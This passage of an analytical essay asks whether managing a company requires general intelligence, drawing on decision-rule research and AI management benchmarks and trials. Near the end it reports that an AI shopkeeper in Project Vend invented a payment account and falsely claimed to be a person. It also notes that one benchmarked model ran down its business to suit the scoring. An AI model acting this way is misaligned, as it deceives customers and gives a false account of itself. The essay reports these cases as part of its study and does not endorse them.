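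A developer could add a tool that searches for such connections, and another when that one misses something, but cost limits this approach. A tool that costs $50,000 to build recovers its cost within five years if it saves $200 of a manager's time every week. A tool for a problem that comes up once in ten years may never recover its cost unless many firms share it. A system that can learn unfamiliar tasks has an advantage with rare problems, because nobody has to build a tool for them beforehand. Drexler would answer that automated development makes new tools cheap, but his answer relies on a service that can produce a tool for almost any problem.

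Shear expects widespread automation of management to make companies flatter, but he wrote that there are "occasional key decisions you can't replace", so nobody can truly replace the chief executive. His view is therefore compatible with the hardness claim. He also said that good chief executives mostly find problems rather than solutions, but he thought software could take over that part too. If he is right on both points, only the key decisions would remain for people. Those might take a few days a year and still account for most of a chief executive's value.

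### Whether the services are narrow

Even if a set of services could run the furniture company, the set might not be narrow. In a talk transcribed as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that the C in his abbreviation, for "comprehensive", "does the work of the G in AGI". He avoids the term AGI because people take it to mean a single agent. But services that can develop a new service for any task could learn patent law as readily as the furniture trade. A company run by such services would disprove the belief that only a single, person-like agent can run one, but it would not disprove the hardness claim, because the services together would have a general ability to learn.

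Language models have made the distinction between narrow and general tools harder to draw. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a 2023 update, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single technology now translates, summarises, answers medical questions and writes code. He admitted that this significantly weakens his argument that a single general system would be more complex than a set of services, but does not defeat it. Langlois had also expected machines to remain specialised, because he thought it would make economic sense to keep building them that way.

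Drexler replies that developers still get cheaper and more reliable results by adapting a general model to particular tasks. This is true, but the hardness claim is about a model's abilities, whatever role it is given. If the furniture company's forecasting, pricing and legal tools are all the same language model with different instructions, each tool has a narrow role, but the model behind them may be fairly general. A company that ran well on such tools would show that nobody needs to build a single AI executive, but not that a system able to do only a limited set of tasks could do the work.

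### Simple rules and expert judgement

Expert judgement has turned out to be surprisingly easy to match in many fields, though defenders of the hardness claim tend to assume that an experienced executive's judgement is hard to match. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how people will behave, such as whether a paroled prisoner will reoffend. An expert can study the case and form an opinion, or a clerk can enter a few facts into a formula based on earlier cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and the formula almost always did at least as well.

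Later research supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were 136 studies, and the experts did better in no more than 5% of them. In many of the others, the two methods were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula because it costs less. Experts seem to be good at collecting information but worse at combining it. For example, they may notice when job candidates avoid a question, but give that fact great weight one day and none the next.

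E. H. Bowman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied a similar idea to managers in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), which studied how firms schedule production and employment. The usual approach was to work out the best schedule from a model of the firm's costs. Bowman instead fitted a rule to the managers' past decisions and tested the method on half a dozen cases. For the furniture company, such a rule might set next month's output at a fraction of expected sales minus a fraction of the stock in the warehouse, with both fractions based on what the manager usually does.

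A copy of a manager can do better than the manager because it is more consistent. According to *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (1969), Bowman believed that managers make good decisions on average but may vary a great deal. Suppose the furniture company loses $10 times the square of any error in its timber order, measured in tonnes. The manager orders 2 tonnes too much on average, and the orders vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6 tonnes for no good reason. The expected loss is 10 × (2² + 6²), or $400 an order. A rule that copies the manager's average behaviour keeps the bias but removes the variation, so its expected loss is 10 × 2², or $40 an order.

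This assumes that the rule takes account of everything relevant, and in practice it will miss some things, such as a rumour that the sawmill is about to close. Let b be the manager's average error and σ the standard deviation of the pointless variation. Let τ be the standard deviation of the part of the right answer that the manager can see and the rule cannot. If the manager uses that extra information correctly, and the rule shares the same average error, the expected losses are:

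- Manager: 10 × (b² + σ²)
- Rule: 10 × (b² + τ²)

The rule does better whenever τ is smaller than σ. In an ordinary month, τ might be 3 tonnes, and the rule would lose $130 an order while the manager would lose $400. If the sawmill might close, τ could be 10 tonnes, and the rule would lose $1,040. The 1969 study compared an electronics firm's actual production plans with plans based on its average past behaviour, and the results also depended partly on how much the manager knew about future sales.

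In Meehl's well-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In business, managers seem to see such exceptions more often than they occur. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into high, middle and low groups, and managers saw the result but could overrule it (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). The firms introduced the test gradually, so the economists could compare how long workers stayed with and without it. The test increased the time workers stayed by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average.

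Choosing a director is closer to an executive's work than hiring a shop assistant is. In *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning* (2021), Isil Erel, Léa Stern, Chenhao Tan and Michael Weisbach trained algorithms on past appointments to company boards and tested them on later ones. They measured directors' performance by shareholder support in elections. The directors whom the algorithms expected to do badly did worse than a realistic pool of other candidates, so the algorithms could identify some of the boards' mistakes in advance. These directors were also more likely to be men, to hold many directorships and to have large networks.

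All these rules cover decisions that firms make repeatedly and whose outcomes someone can measure. A chain that hires 500 shop assistants a year soon has enough cases for a formula, but the furniture company may appoint a finance director only once in six years. It can borrow cases from other firms, as Erel and her colleagues did, but then it needs an outcome that all those firms record, such as shareholders' votes, which are an imperfect measure of how well a director advises a company in a crisis. Someone also has to choose the question that the formula will answer. Erel's algorithms can rank candidates for a board, but someone has to realise that the board needs a person who knows Germany.

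Business games come closer to strategy because opponents respond. In *The Value of Decision Making in a Complex Environment* (1981), Robin Hogarth and Spyros Makridakis set human teams against simple, arbitrarily chosen decision rules. The rules beat 41% of the teams on average when they were applied consistently, but only 19% when a random element was added. Most teams still beat the rules, so thinking about the decisions probably helped, but consistency alone more than doubled the share of teams that the rules beat.

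*Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment* (1978) also supports Bowman's idea. It reports that simple rules described the players' decisions well and that erratic and biased decisions were related to rank. Remus, in *Consistency in Business Games*, found that consistency differed significantly between industries in the same game, so the benefit of replacing a manager with a rule probably varies by industry too. But a game, unlike a real company, has a fixed list of moves.

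The main gap in the argument for the hardness claim was that an AI might copy human executives, and this research strengthens the case that it could. An AI that imitates executives does not have to repeat their inconsistency, so it might do better than the median executive on routine decisions.

### Many ordinary decisions

Byrnes thinks humans will always be better than language models at running companies, though not better than every future kind of AI. The reader who expects software to coordinate better than managers replied that today's language models could already be the basis of a highly competitive management system. The reader granted that it would be far worse than a top executive at any single decision, but said it would be competing with a whole hierarchy of managers who have their own departments to defend. Copies of one AI system could share the same information and would have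 no budgets to protect. The reader compared the system to a computer opponent in a strategy game that plans badly but controls every unit on the map at once.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of a company's value comes from a few decisions. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions a month. The chief executive makes the 20 most important and obtains 90% of their possible value, while other managers make the remaining 980 and obtain 60%. An AI system would obtain 70% on every decision. If each ordinary decision could be worth up to $1,000, the results depend as follows on the possible value of each important one:

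| Who decides | Important decisions worth $10,000 each | Important decisions worth $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Human executive and managers | $768,000 | $1,488,000 |
| AI system alone | $826,000 | $1,386,000 |
| Human executive with AI managers | $866,000 | $1,586,000 |

The AI system does better than the human hierarchy as long as each important decision is worth less than $24,500. But a human executive with AI managers does best in both cases. The reader accepted something close to this, and later added that a very good human chief executive with AI management would probably stay ahead of AI alone for a long time.

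The reader's main evidence was that the best AI systems forecast real events about as well as people do, which is relevant because most business decisions depend on a forecast. However, a forecaster usually answers a question that someone else has written, and learns the answer on a known date. The furniture company's problem in Germany was that nobody had asked about the retailer.

Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. If n managers estimate the same figure, each with error variance v and a correlation of r between any two errors, the variance of their average is v × (r + (1 − r)/n). The variance falls to 0.24v for 20 human managers with a correlation of 0.2, but only to about 0.9v for 20 copies of an AI system with a correlation of 0.9. A human firm gains this advantage only if it listens to its managers and they report honestly, which the reader doubts. Still, disagreement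 within a hierarchy gives some protection against a shared error, and a company run by copies would need another way to get it.

The system in this argument is hardly narrow. It would take over decisions about purchasing, hiring, sales and finance, read everything the company wrote and make forecasts on almost any subject. Its advantage comes from applying a broad ability to far more decisions than one person could consider. If it worked, it would refute the hardness claim under a demanding definition of AGI, such as matching a well-educated adult in every domain. Under a modest definition, such as "baby AGI", it would probably count as an AGI.

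### Tasks that once seemed to need general intelligence

Past claims that some task needs general intelligence have often been wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. He imagined it refusing a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, showing that chess at that level doesn't require general intelligence.

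Translation seemed a safer example. In 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, giving the example "The box was in the pen." To translate "pen" correctly, a translator has to know that a box fits inside a child's playpen but not a writing instrument. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need an encyclopaedia's worth of such knowledge. Yet by the late 2010s, millions of people were using translation programs that had learned mainly from pairs of translated texts and could do little else.

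Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, designed another test of everyday knowledge in 2011, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the program must say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. In a public contest in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models that had also trained on similar puzzles were scoring about 90%.

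These cases do not all carry the same weight, because some of the systems that succeeded were not narrow:

| Task | What succeeded | Bearing on the hardness claim for that task |
|---|---|---|
| World-class chess | A program that only played chess | Refutes it |
| Labelling photographs | Networks trained on labelled pictures | Refutes it for labelling, but not for seeing as well as a person |
| Translation | Networks trained on translated texts, later broad language models | Refutes it for everyday translation; the best recent results come from broad models |
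| Winograd schemas | Language models trained on general text | Refutes it only if those models lack general intelligence |

The tasks that depend more on everyday knowledge than chess does were mastered wholly or partly by broad systems, and management is more like those tasks than like chess. The record is also biased because it includes only tasks that machines have mastered. A task that really requires general intelligence could not appear in it as a success for a narrow system. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who feels certain that a task needs general intelligence, but it does not show how likely such a person is to be wrong about management too.

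Critics also accuse defenders of such claims of redefining intelligence after every AI success. People often credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb the methods that work, while AI researchers keep the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that people call a system "just computation" once they understand it. If this pattern holds, people might see a program run the furniture company for five years and conclude only that the job had never taken much intelligence.

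When a narrow system succeeds at a task, it is sometimes correct to conclude that the task never required general intelligence. Hofstadter thought chess required it, but Deep Blue showed that searching through enormous numbers of positions was enough. Someone who then decided that chess doesn't need general intelligence was revising a belief about chess, not protecting a theory. The same would be true of someone who stopped claiming that running a company requires general intelligence after a narrow system succeeded as a manager. Critics can fairly accuse people of protecting the theory if they keep the claim by deciding afterwards that the company was too easy, or by calling the system general merely because it succeeded.

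### Simon's forecast

People who expected machines to succeed have also been wrong. Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel prize in economics, studied both organisations and artificial intelligence. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a speech he wrote with the computer scientist Allen Newell, in which he said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within about ten years, which was about thirty years too early. In 1960, the editors of a book asked him, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Simon predicted that machines would be technically capable of managing corporations by 1985, but no machine was close to being able to do so by then.

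Langlois nevertheless thinks the predictions in the 1960 essay have held up remarkably well. He focuses on how Simon expected people and machines to divide the work. Simon relied on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what he or she is relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. He thought people's greatest remaining advantages included flexible senses, flexible hands and a brain that serves as a "flexible general-purpose problem-solving device". Langlois similarly expects machines to take well-structured tasks and people to keep those that need judgement in ambiguous or surprising situations. Simon's account of how work would be divided predicted the office of 1985 much better than his forecast of what machines would be able to do.

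Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) distinguishes programmed from nonprogrammed decisions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs often enough for the organisation to have a definite procedure for it, as with reordering timber when stock runs low, and nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, unstructured and important. Most decisions lie between these extremes, and their position can change. Entering Germany is a nonprogrammed decision for the furniture company, but a multinational that opens in a new country every year may have a checklist for it. Narrow tools can take over a decision once firms have turned it into a procedure.

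Simon expected the nonprogrammed decisions to be made eventually by general problem-solving programs, not narrow tools. He and Newell were developing one such program, the General Problem Solver, which tried to solve many kinds of problems with methods that people use. He thought machines would be able to manage companies by 1985 because he expected them to be general problem-solvers by then, so his forecast gives little support to the view that narrow tools are enough.

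## What simulated companies show

Researchers can restart a simulated company from the same position repeatedly, which they can't do with a real one. They can also include the difficulties that the argument for the hardness claim relies on, such as delayed results and rivals who respond, and test whether a simple program can handle them.

*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) describes an early test by Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge. They asked 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, to run a car maker in a computer game, and compared their results with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better than the best human players on most measures, but the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner because it coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic.

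Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, gives a model a vending machine to stock and price. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports that in the second version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over a simulated year. Once a model has found workable suppliers and products, it can keep earning by restocking the same products. Chen and colleagues also criticise the use of a language model to play the suppliers, because it may reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

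### A software start-up

Chen and colleagues at Princeton University designed CEO-Bench so that money spent today pays off much later. A model runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the simulation ends after 500 days or as soon as cash falls below zero. The score is the cash left at the end.

The model makes decisions once a week. It can search a database of 19 tables, which covers subscriptions, payments, support requests and so on. It acts through 34 tools, which set prices, buy advertising, fund development, add computing capacity, commission market research and negotiate with large customers. It can write programs to combine these tools. At the start of each week, the researchers' software clears the model's record of earlier actions and leaves only its instructions and a memory file that the model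 writes itself.

The simulated customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the model can discover only by paying for research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. A customer might accept a quality of 40 at $10 a month but demand 60 at $25. Customers subscribe if the price is below their maximum and the quality is high enough, and they reconsider at each monthly bill. The model never sees these preferences, so it has to work them out from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network.

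The number of potential customers a group produces each day is random, with an average of roughly:

reputation × room left in the market × current conditions × (response to advertising + referrals)

"Current conditions" combines the season, the state of the economy, reactions to the company's posts and temporary surges in demand. Because the terms are multiplied together, a mistake in one part of the business weakens the others. If poor support halves the company's reputation, the same advertising brings in half as many people.

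Competitors appear only as a formula that raises what customers expect. Some of these increases follow a random schedule, and others respond to the company. If NovaMind has improved its product for everyone, a competitor can cancel 20% to 50% of the improvement that rivals have not yet matched. Improvements aimed at a single customer group last longer, because competitors copy them more slowly.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each, as well as a rule-based policy that uses no language model. The policy keeps prices fixed, spends set amounts on development and advertising for one customer group, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use.

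| Manager | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based policy | $15.8 million | – | 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 | 401 |

The other eleven models all finished with less than $100,000 or went bankrupt every time. Across all the models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million in its best run, then lost nearly all of it.

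The bankruptcies matter as much as the best results. All three runs of each model used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulation's chance events. Sol began with the same market each time, but it made $11.3 million once and went bankrupt around day 190 twice. Much of that difference must come from Sol's own choices. An owner who hired Sol would get one of these runs without knowing in advance which one, so the best of three is a poor guide to how well Sol would manage.

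Final cash is also an odd measure of success, because it ignores what the company could earn after the simulation ends on day 500. Fable 5 still had customers at the end, but Opus 4.8 lost all its customers partway through, and Sol had none left by day 420. Sol had made its money early and then let the business run down. That makes sense under this scoring, but it would probably alarm the owners of a real software company.

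Stronger models did some of what good managers do. Fable 5 directed 88% of its development spending at particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than the weakest models, and they wrote contingency plans. Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in the run. It did all this with only a memory file to carry information from one week to the next, which supports the idea that written records can partly make up for a model's lack of long-term memory.

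Chen and colleagues estimate that the most a company could earn is about $2.2 billion, which would make even the rule-based policy's result less than 1% of what is possible. They call the estimate loose, and it is probably far too high. They assume that the company wins and keeps every customer group at the highest price each will pay, then multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for friction. They also assume that the company starts ten research projects on the first day, which cost $9.2 million in total, although NovaMind has only $1 million.

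The researchers also ran a 50-day version to see whether the models failed only because the task was so long. No model they tested finished above its starting balance. This suggests that the models have trouble coordinating decisions even over a short period, but 50 days may not be long enough for anyone to make a profit. In Fable 5's best 500-day run, cash had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30, before its investments paid off.

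The choice of harness also made a large difference. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' own simple harness, and Sol did worse in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are commercial products for programmers, and the models took far fewer actions per simulated day in them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the products' built-in instructions suit programming better than management. A poor result may therefore reflect the harness as much as the model.

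### Eight companies in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight companies in the same market, each run by a different language model, so competitors can invent responses, which competitors simulated by a formula cannot do. Every company starts with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 of stock and sells the same three products for 500 days. Customers have about 690 chances to buy each day in total, so a sale for one company is often a lost sale for another. Each week, the models choose prices, stock levels, marketing, development and capacity without seeing their rivals' private records. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the $516,000 it started with.

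A company can profit by growing the market or by taking rivals' customers, so its profit is a poor measure of its effect on the others. Yan and colleagues separate the two by running the market again with one model replaced. To measure the effect of GPT-6 Astra, for example, they first run the market with all eight models. They then give Astra's company to a fixed rule-based policy and repeat the run with the same random seed and the same seven rivals, which are free to react differently. Astra's own gain is its score minus the score of the rule that replaced it. Its effect on rivals is the difference in their combined score between the two runs, and the two effects add up to the change in the whole market.

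They did this with three random seeds for each of the eight models. There were 27 runs in total, including the runs with all eight models.

| Manager | Mean score | Own gain over the rule | Effect on seven rivals | Change in the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | +$116,000 | +$350,000 | +$467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | +$132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | +$23,000 | +$134,000 | +$157,000 |
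| Rule-based policy | −$47,000 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | −$327,000 | −$131,000 | −$458,000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | −$460,000 | −$180,000 | −$640,000 |

Astra and Sol have similar scores, but they seem to earn their money differently. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity and won more orders. Its rivals cut their own spending but lost more revenue than they saved. Astra kept trimming stock and unused capacity, and its rivals saved more than they lost in revenue. The companies as a group still lost money with Astra among them, but less than when the rule took its place.

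The evidence for these effects is thin. Astra's presence improved the total in all three seeds, but Sol's reduced it in only two. Yan and colleagues also measured the effect of each model on each rival. The average effect was larger than its standard deviation across five runs in only four of the 56 pairs.

The ranking of the managers is more reliable. Astra came first in two repeats of the experiment, and Sol came second in one and third in the other. Still, 145 of the 216 results were losses, and 16 companies went bankrupt. None of Astra's companies did, and they gained about 23% of their starting value on average.

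Yan and colleagues also replaced each model with an executive that did nothing, so the company kept its original prices and reordered stock automatically. In these comparisons, which used one seed, Sonnet 5 scored about $132,000 less than the inactive executive, and Doubao scored about $338,000 less. The rule outscored the inactive executive in every company, by roughly $100,000 to $145,000.

### Twenty years at a football club

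A simple rule did much worse in *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A model manages a football club in a 16-club league for 20 simulated years, making decisions at about 340 to 400 points. It buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, picks the team and invests in facilities and young players. The club's board can fire it. As in CEO-Bench, the model keeps only its own notes between decisions, though it can look up the club's past results.

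Nobody in the game can see how good a player really is, and scouts have permanent biases. A seller whose price the model fails to meet raises the price next time. The final score for a completed run is:

S = 18 ln(1 + H/60) ± 10 ln(1 + |V|/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

H is the points earned from honours, V is the change in the club's value after inflation, and M is the value of its players. The middle term is negative if the club lost value. Because of the logarithms, repeating one kind of success adds less each time. A league title is worth 100 honours points, but the first adds about 17.7 to the score and the second only about 8.7. A manager whose career ends early loses part of any positive score.

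Wang and colleagues tested 15 models with three seeds each, against 15 clubs run by fixed programs. Every model completed the 20 years in every run.

| Manager | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Program that can see hidden information | 95.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best model) | 90.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst model) | 36.9 |
| Careful rule-based policy | 17.1 |
| Doing nothing | −0.9 |
| Random actions | −17.2 |

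The careful policy finished far below the weakest model, even though its rules are sensible. It keeps wages below 60% of revenue, renews the contracts of good young players, sells players over 32 and rests tired ones.

The program at the top of the table is also a fixed set of rules, but it reads every player's true ability and the exact price each seller would accept. It needs only one offer to buy a player, while the typical model needed about 30 and even Fable 5 needed nine. So a manager with the right information can do the job without general intelligence, and much of what the models add is the ability to cope without that information.

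Six people who had never played the game also tried it once each. The best scored 74.6, which was above the average of only the three lowest models, and another scored 60.0. Their boards permanently fired the other four, none of whom scored above 5.4. These results don't show how an experienced manager would do. But most of these generally intelligent people could not do the job at the first attempt, which illustrates the problem with the inclusion claim.

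The beginners had some strengths that the models lacked. One reasoned that because players improve and wages rise, it is best to sign everyone for the maximum five years, and did so for the rest of the game. No model stated this rule. Another beginner let weak reserves go, saw the team suffer when its best players were tired or injured, and changed the policy. Models that changed tactics mid-game tended to score lower. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should spend its idle cash on better players, but finished with about 2.1 billion of the game's credits unspent.

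Wang and colleagues then put all 15 models and the careful rule-based policy in one league. The policy's career ended in the third year. Fable 5 came first again, but its score dropped from 90.9 to 76.3. Ten models won the title at least once, whereas in the earlier test each of the four best runs ended with an unbroken series of titles. A model's advantage over fixed programs seems to shrink when rivals can bid for the same players, much as a firm's advantage from an AI system would shrink once its competitors had one too. However, the researchers ran only one such league, so small differences between the models mean little.

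The length of the game also affected the rankings. In one of the solo seeds, the ranking after five years correlated at only 0.19 with the final ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished twelfth.

### Dividing a budget

Running a company often means choosing between colleagues who disagree. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a separate benchmark, also called CEO-Bench. A model is given a description of a fictional company's divisions, finances and past decisions. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing give conflicting advice, and the model decides how much money to move between divisions. The benchmark has 13 such scenarios, and a program scores each plan against ranges the researchers consider acceptable.

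In one scenario, the company had put more and more money into a growing division, whose market then shrank by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the company's resources and scored 35 out of 100. Qwen-Plus moved 22% and scored 88. In another, the company was short of cash and the marketing chief wanted to move 20–25% of its resources into a promising platform. Haiku moved 21%, more than the finance and technology chiefs thought safe, and scored 54. Qwen-Plus moved 7%, which the program rated as too cautious.

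Average scores ranged from 64 to 74. Nearly all the plans met the financial constraints, and the most common fault was too much caution. Dai and colleagues tested five small or older models and ran each scenario once, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems. The scores also measure agreement with the researchers' view of good strategy, since the simulation doesn't show whether a plan would have made money. The same language model wrote the four executives' advice and then made the decision, so there was little disagreement to resolve.

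### What a successful rule shows

The rule-based policy in the Princeton benchmark doesn't have general intelligence by any definition. It cannot read a complaint, and it would keep charging $25 a month for its middle plan whatever customers said. It still finished with more money than any model, so the hardness claim is false for this simulated task, which is therefore not AGI-complete. This conclusion applies to a standard of $15.8 million, and nobody knows whether such a simple rule, or anything else, could make $200 million.

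This result does not show that a similar rule could run a real software company. Chen and colleagues chose the policy by trying 24 combinations of prices, spending levels, target customers and cash reserves, each for the full 500 days, and reported the best one. A real company would need about 33 years to try them all, and it could not return to its first day after each failure. The researchers also searched with the same random seed they used for the models' runs, so they picked the combination that happened to suit that particular market.

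The models had three attempts each, and Chen and colleagues also reported the best of those. But the models could not carry lessons from one attempt to the next. Two of the 24 combinations tied for the best result, so someone who tried three combinations at random would have had only about a 24% chance of including at least one of them.

The policy also had the advantage of using the simulator's table of how well each advertising channel works for each group. The models had to infer this from their sales, and some of the weaker ones did worse than random guessing.

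Yan and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Their rule used no hidden information, and they chose it using different random seeds from those in the main experiment. But they still ran 72 simulations to choose it, equivalent to almost a century of trading. Their published results for all 24 combinations of settings show how much the search helped. In the markets used for the search, the average combination lost about $32,000, only eight made a profit, and the best made $72,000, about $104,000 more than the average. If the same difference applied in the market with the models, a rule with average settings would have scored about −$151,000 and come sixth of nine instead of fourth.

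A supporter of narrow tools could reply that it doesn't matter how anyone found the rule, because the hardness claim is about what a system can do. A developer could search in a simulator and then install the winning rule in a real company. This is a good reply for the simulated task, but for a real company it depends on a simulator accurate enough that the best rule inside it is also good outside. Yan and colleagues' results suggest how demanding that is. The rule made about $79,000 on average in three final checks against eight other rule-based companies, but it lost $47,000 on average against seven language models in the main experiment. That experiment should have been easier, since one fewer company shared the same number of customers. The change of rivals was probably enough to make the rule lose money.

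| | CEO-Bench (Princeton) | CEO Arena | FM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers chose the rule | Best of 24 combinations, with the same seed as the models' runs | Best of 24 combinations, with other seeds | Wrote it by hand |
| Hidden information it used | Which advertising channels work best | None | None |
| Rivals | A formula | Seven language models | 15 fixed programs |
| Rank of the rule | Above all 16 models | Fourth of nine | Below all 15 models |

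Across the three benchmarks, the rule does best where it has the most help and the least inventive opposition. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, so they cannot prove that this is the reason. But the pattern fits both the premise that a fixed policy stops working when other people respond to it and the view that a narrow system needs a lot of practice in conditions close to those it will face.

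The rule's lead may not last either. Astra, which was not included in the Princeton tests, beat a fixed rule in CEO Arena. If later models beat the rule in every simulation, this would show that they manage better than one simple program, but it would not prove the hardness claim, because a more sophisticated narrow program might still beat them.

### What the simulations leave out

| | Staff | Persuasion | Board | Law |
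|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench (Princeton) | None; the company buys development and support with money | Posts can affect growth; large customers bargain by formula | None | None |
| CEO Arena | None | None; companies can't communicate | None | Penalties for failing to deliver some orders |
| FM-Bench | Players with contracts, wages and morale | Bargaining over fees and wages | Can fire the manager | Rules for insolvency |
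| *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* | Four advisers, all voiced by one model | None; the plan takes effect at once | Supplies a priority but doesn't react | Limits such as loan conditions |

Executives spend about 70% of their time with other people, and the simulations omit most of what happens in that time. In the Princeton benchmark, $6,000 spent on development always produces about $6,000 worth of improvement. No engineer resigns, and no head of sales resists a change of strategy. FM-Bench comes closest to simulating staff, since players have morale and can refuse a contract, but the manager persuades them mainly by paying the right wage.

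These omissions could favour either side. If winning people's support is the hardest part of the job, the simulations make management look easier for AI than it is. But staff also help their managers. A finance director would probably have warned Sol before its money ran out, and an experienced employee might have told Fable 5 which advertising channel worked. A model in these simulations has to do the work of a whole company alone, so some of its failures may be in bookkeeping or analysis rather than management.

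Legal duties and outside investors are nearly absent as well. Chen and colleagues say they left out compliance, security and fundraising to keep the simulation affordable. A start-up that runs short of cash in the Princeton benchmark therefore goes bankrupt, whereas a human founder could have asked investors for more money beforehand. Yan and colleagues list financing, labour markets and regulation among the things missing from their simulation.

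Simulated companies leave out work that nobody can list in advance, and this omission matters most for the hardness claim. Every simulation has a fixed set of possible actions, because programmers had to write the consequences of each one. NovaMind's product is just a number for quality, so the company can improve it but can't replace it with a different kind of product. Chen and colleagues explain that they found no reliable way to judge a model's proposals for changing a product. None of these simulations could include the furniture company's rival that began to rent out its benches, because renting would not be an available action. A rule can therefore win in a simulated company without being tested on the kind of problem that defenders of the hardness claim say only general intelligence can solve.

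## What trials in real businesses show

In a real business, an AI manager can face problems that nobody listed in advance, which simulations leave out. However, the businesses in these trials have been very small, and so far nobody has tested a human manager in the same position for comparison.

### An office shop

The best-documented trial is Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, the start-up whose founders created Vending-Bench. In early 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The first phase lasted a month, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project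 Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*.

Claudius decided what to sell, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as its wholesaler. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it started a pre-order service when a customer suggested it.

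Claudius still lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius bought many and sold them at a loss. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that almost every customer was an employee, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. At the end of March it began claiming to be a person, and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

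Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but it blamed many of the mistakes on missing tools and poor instructions, which it expected to be able to fix.

### An AI chief executive

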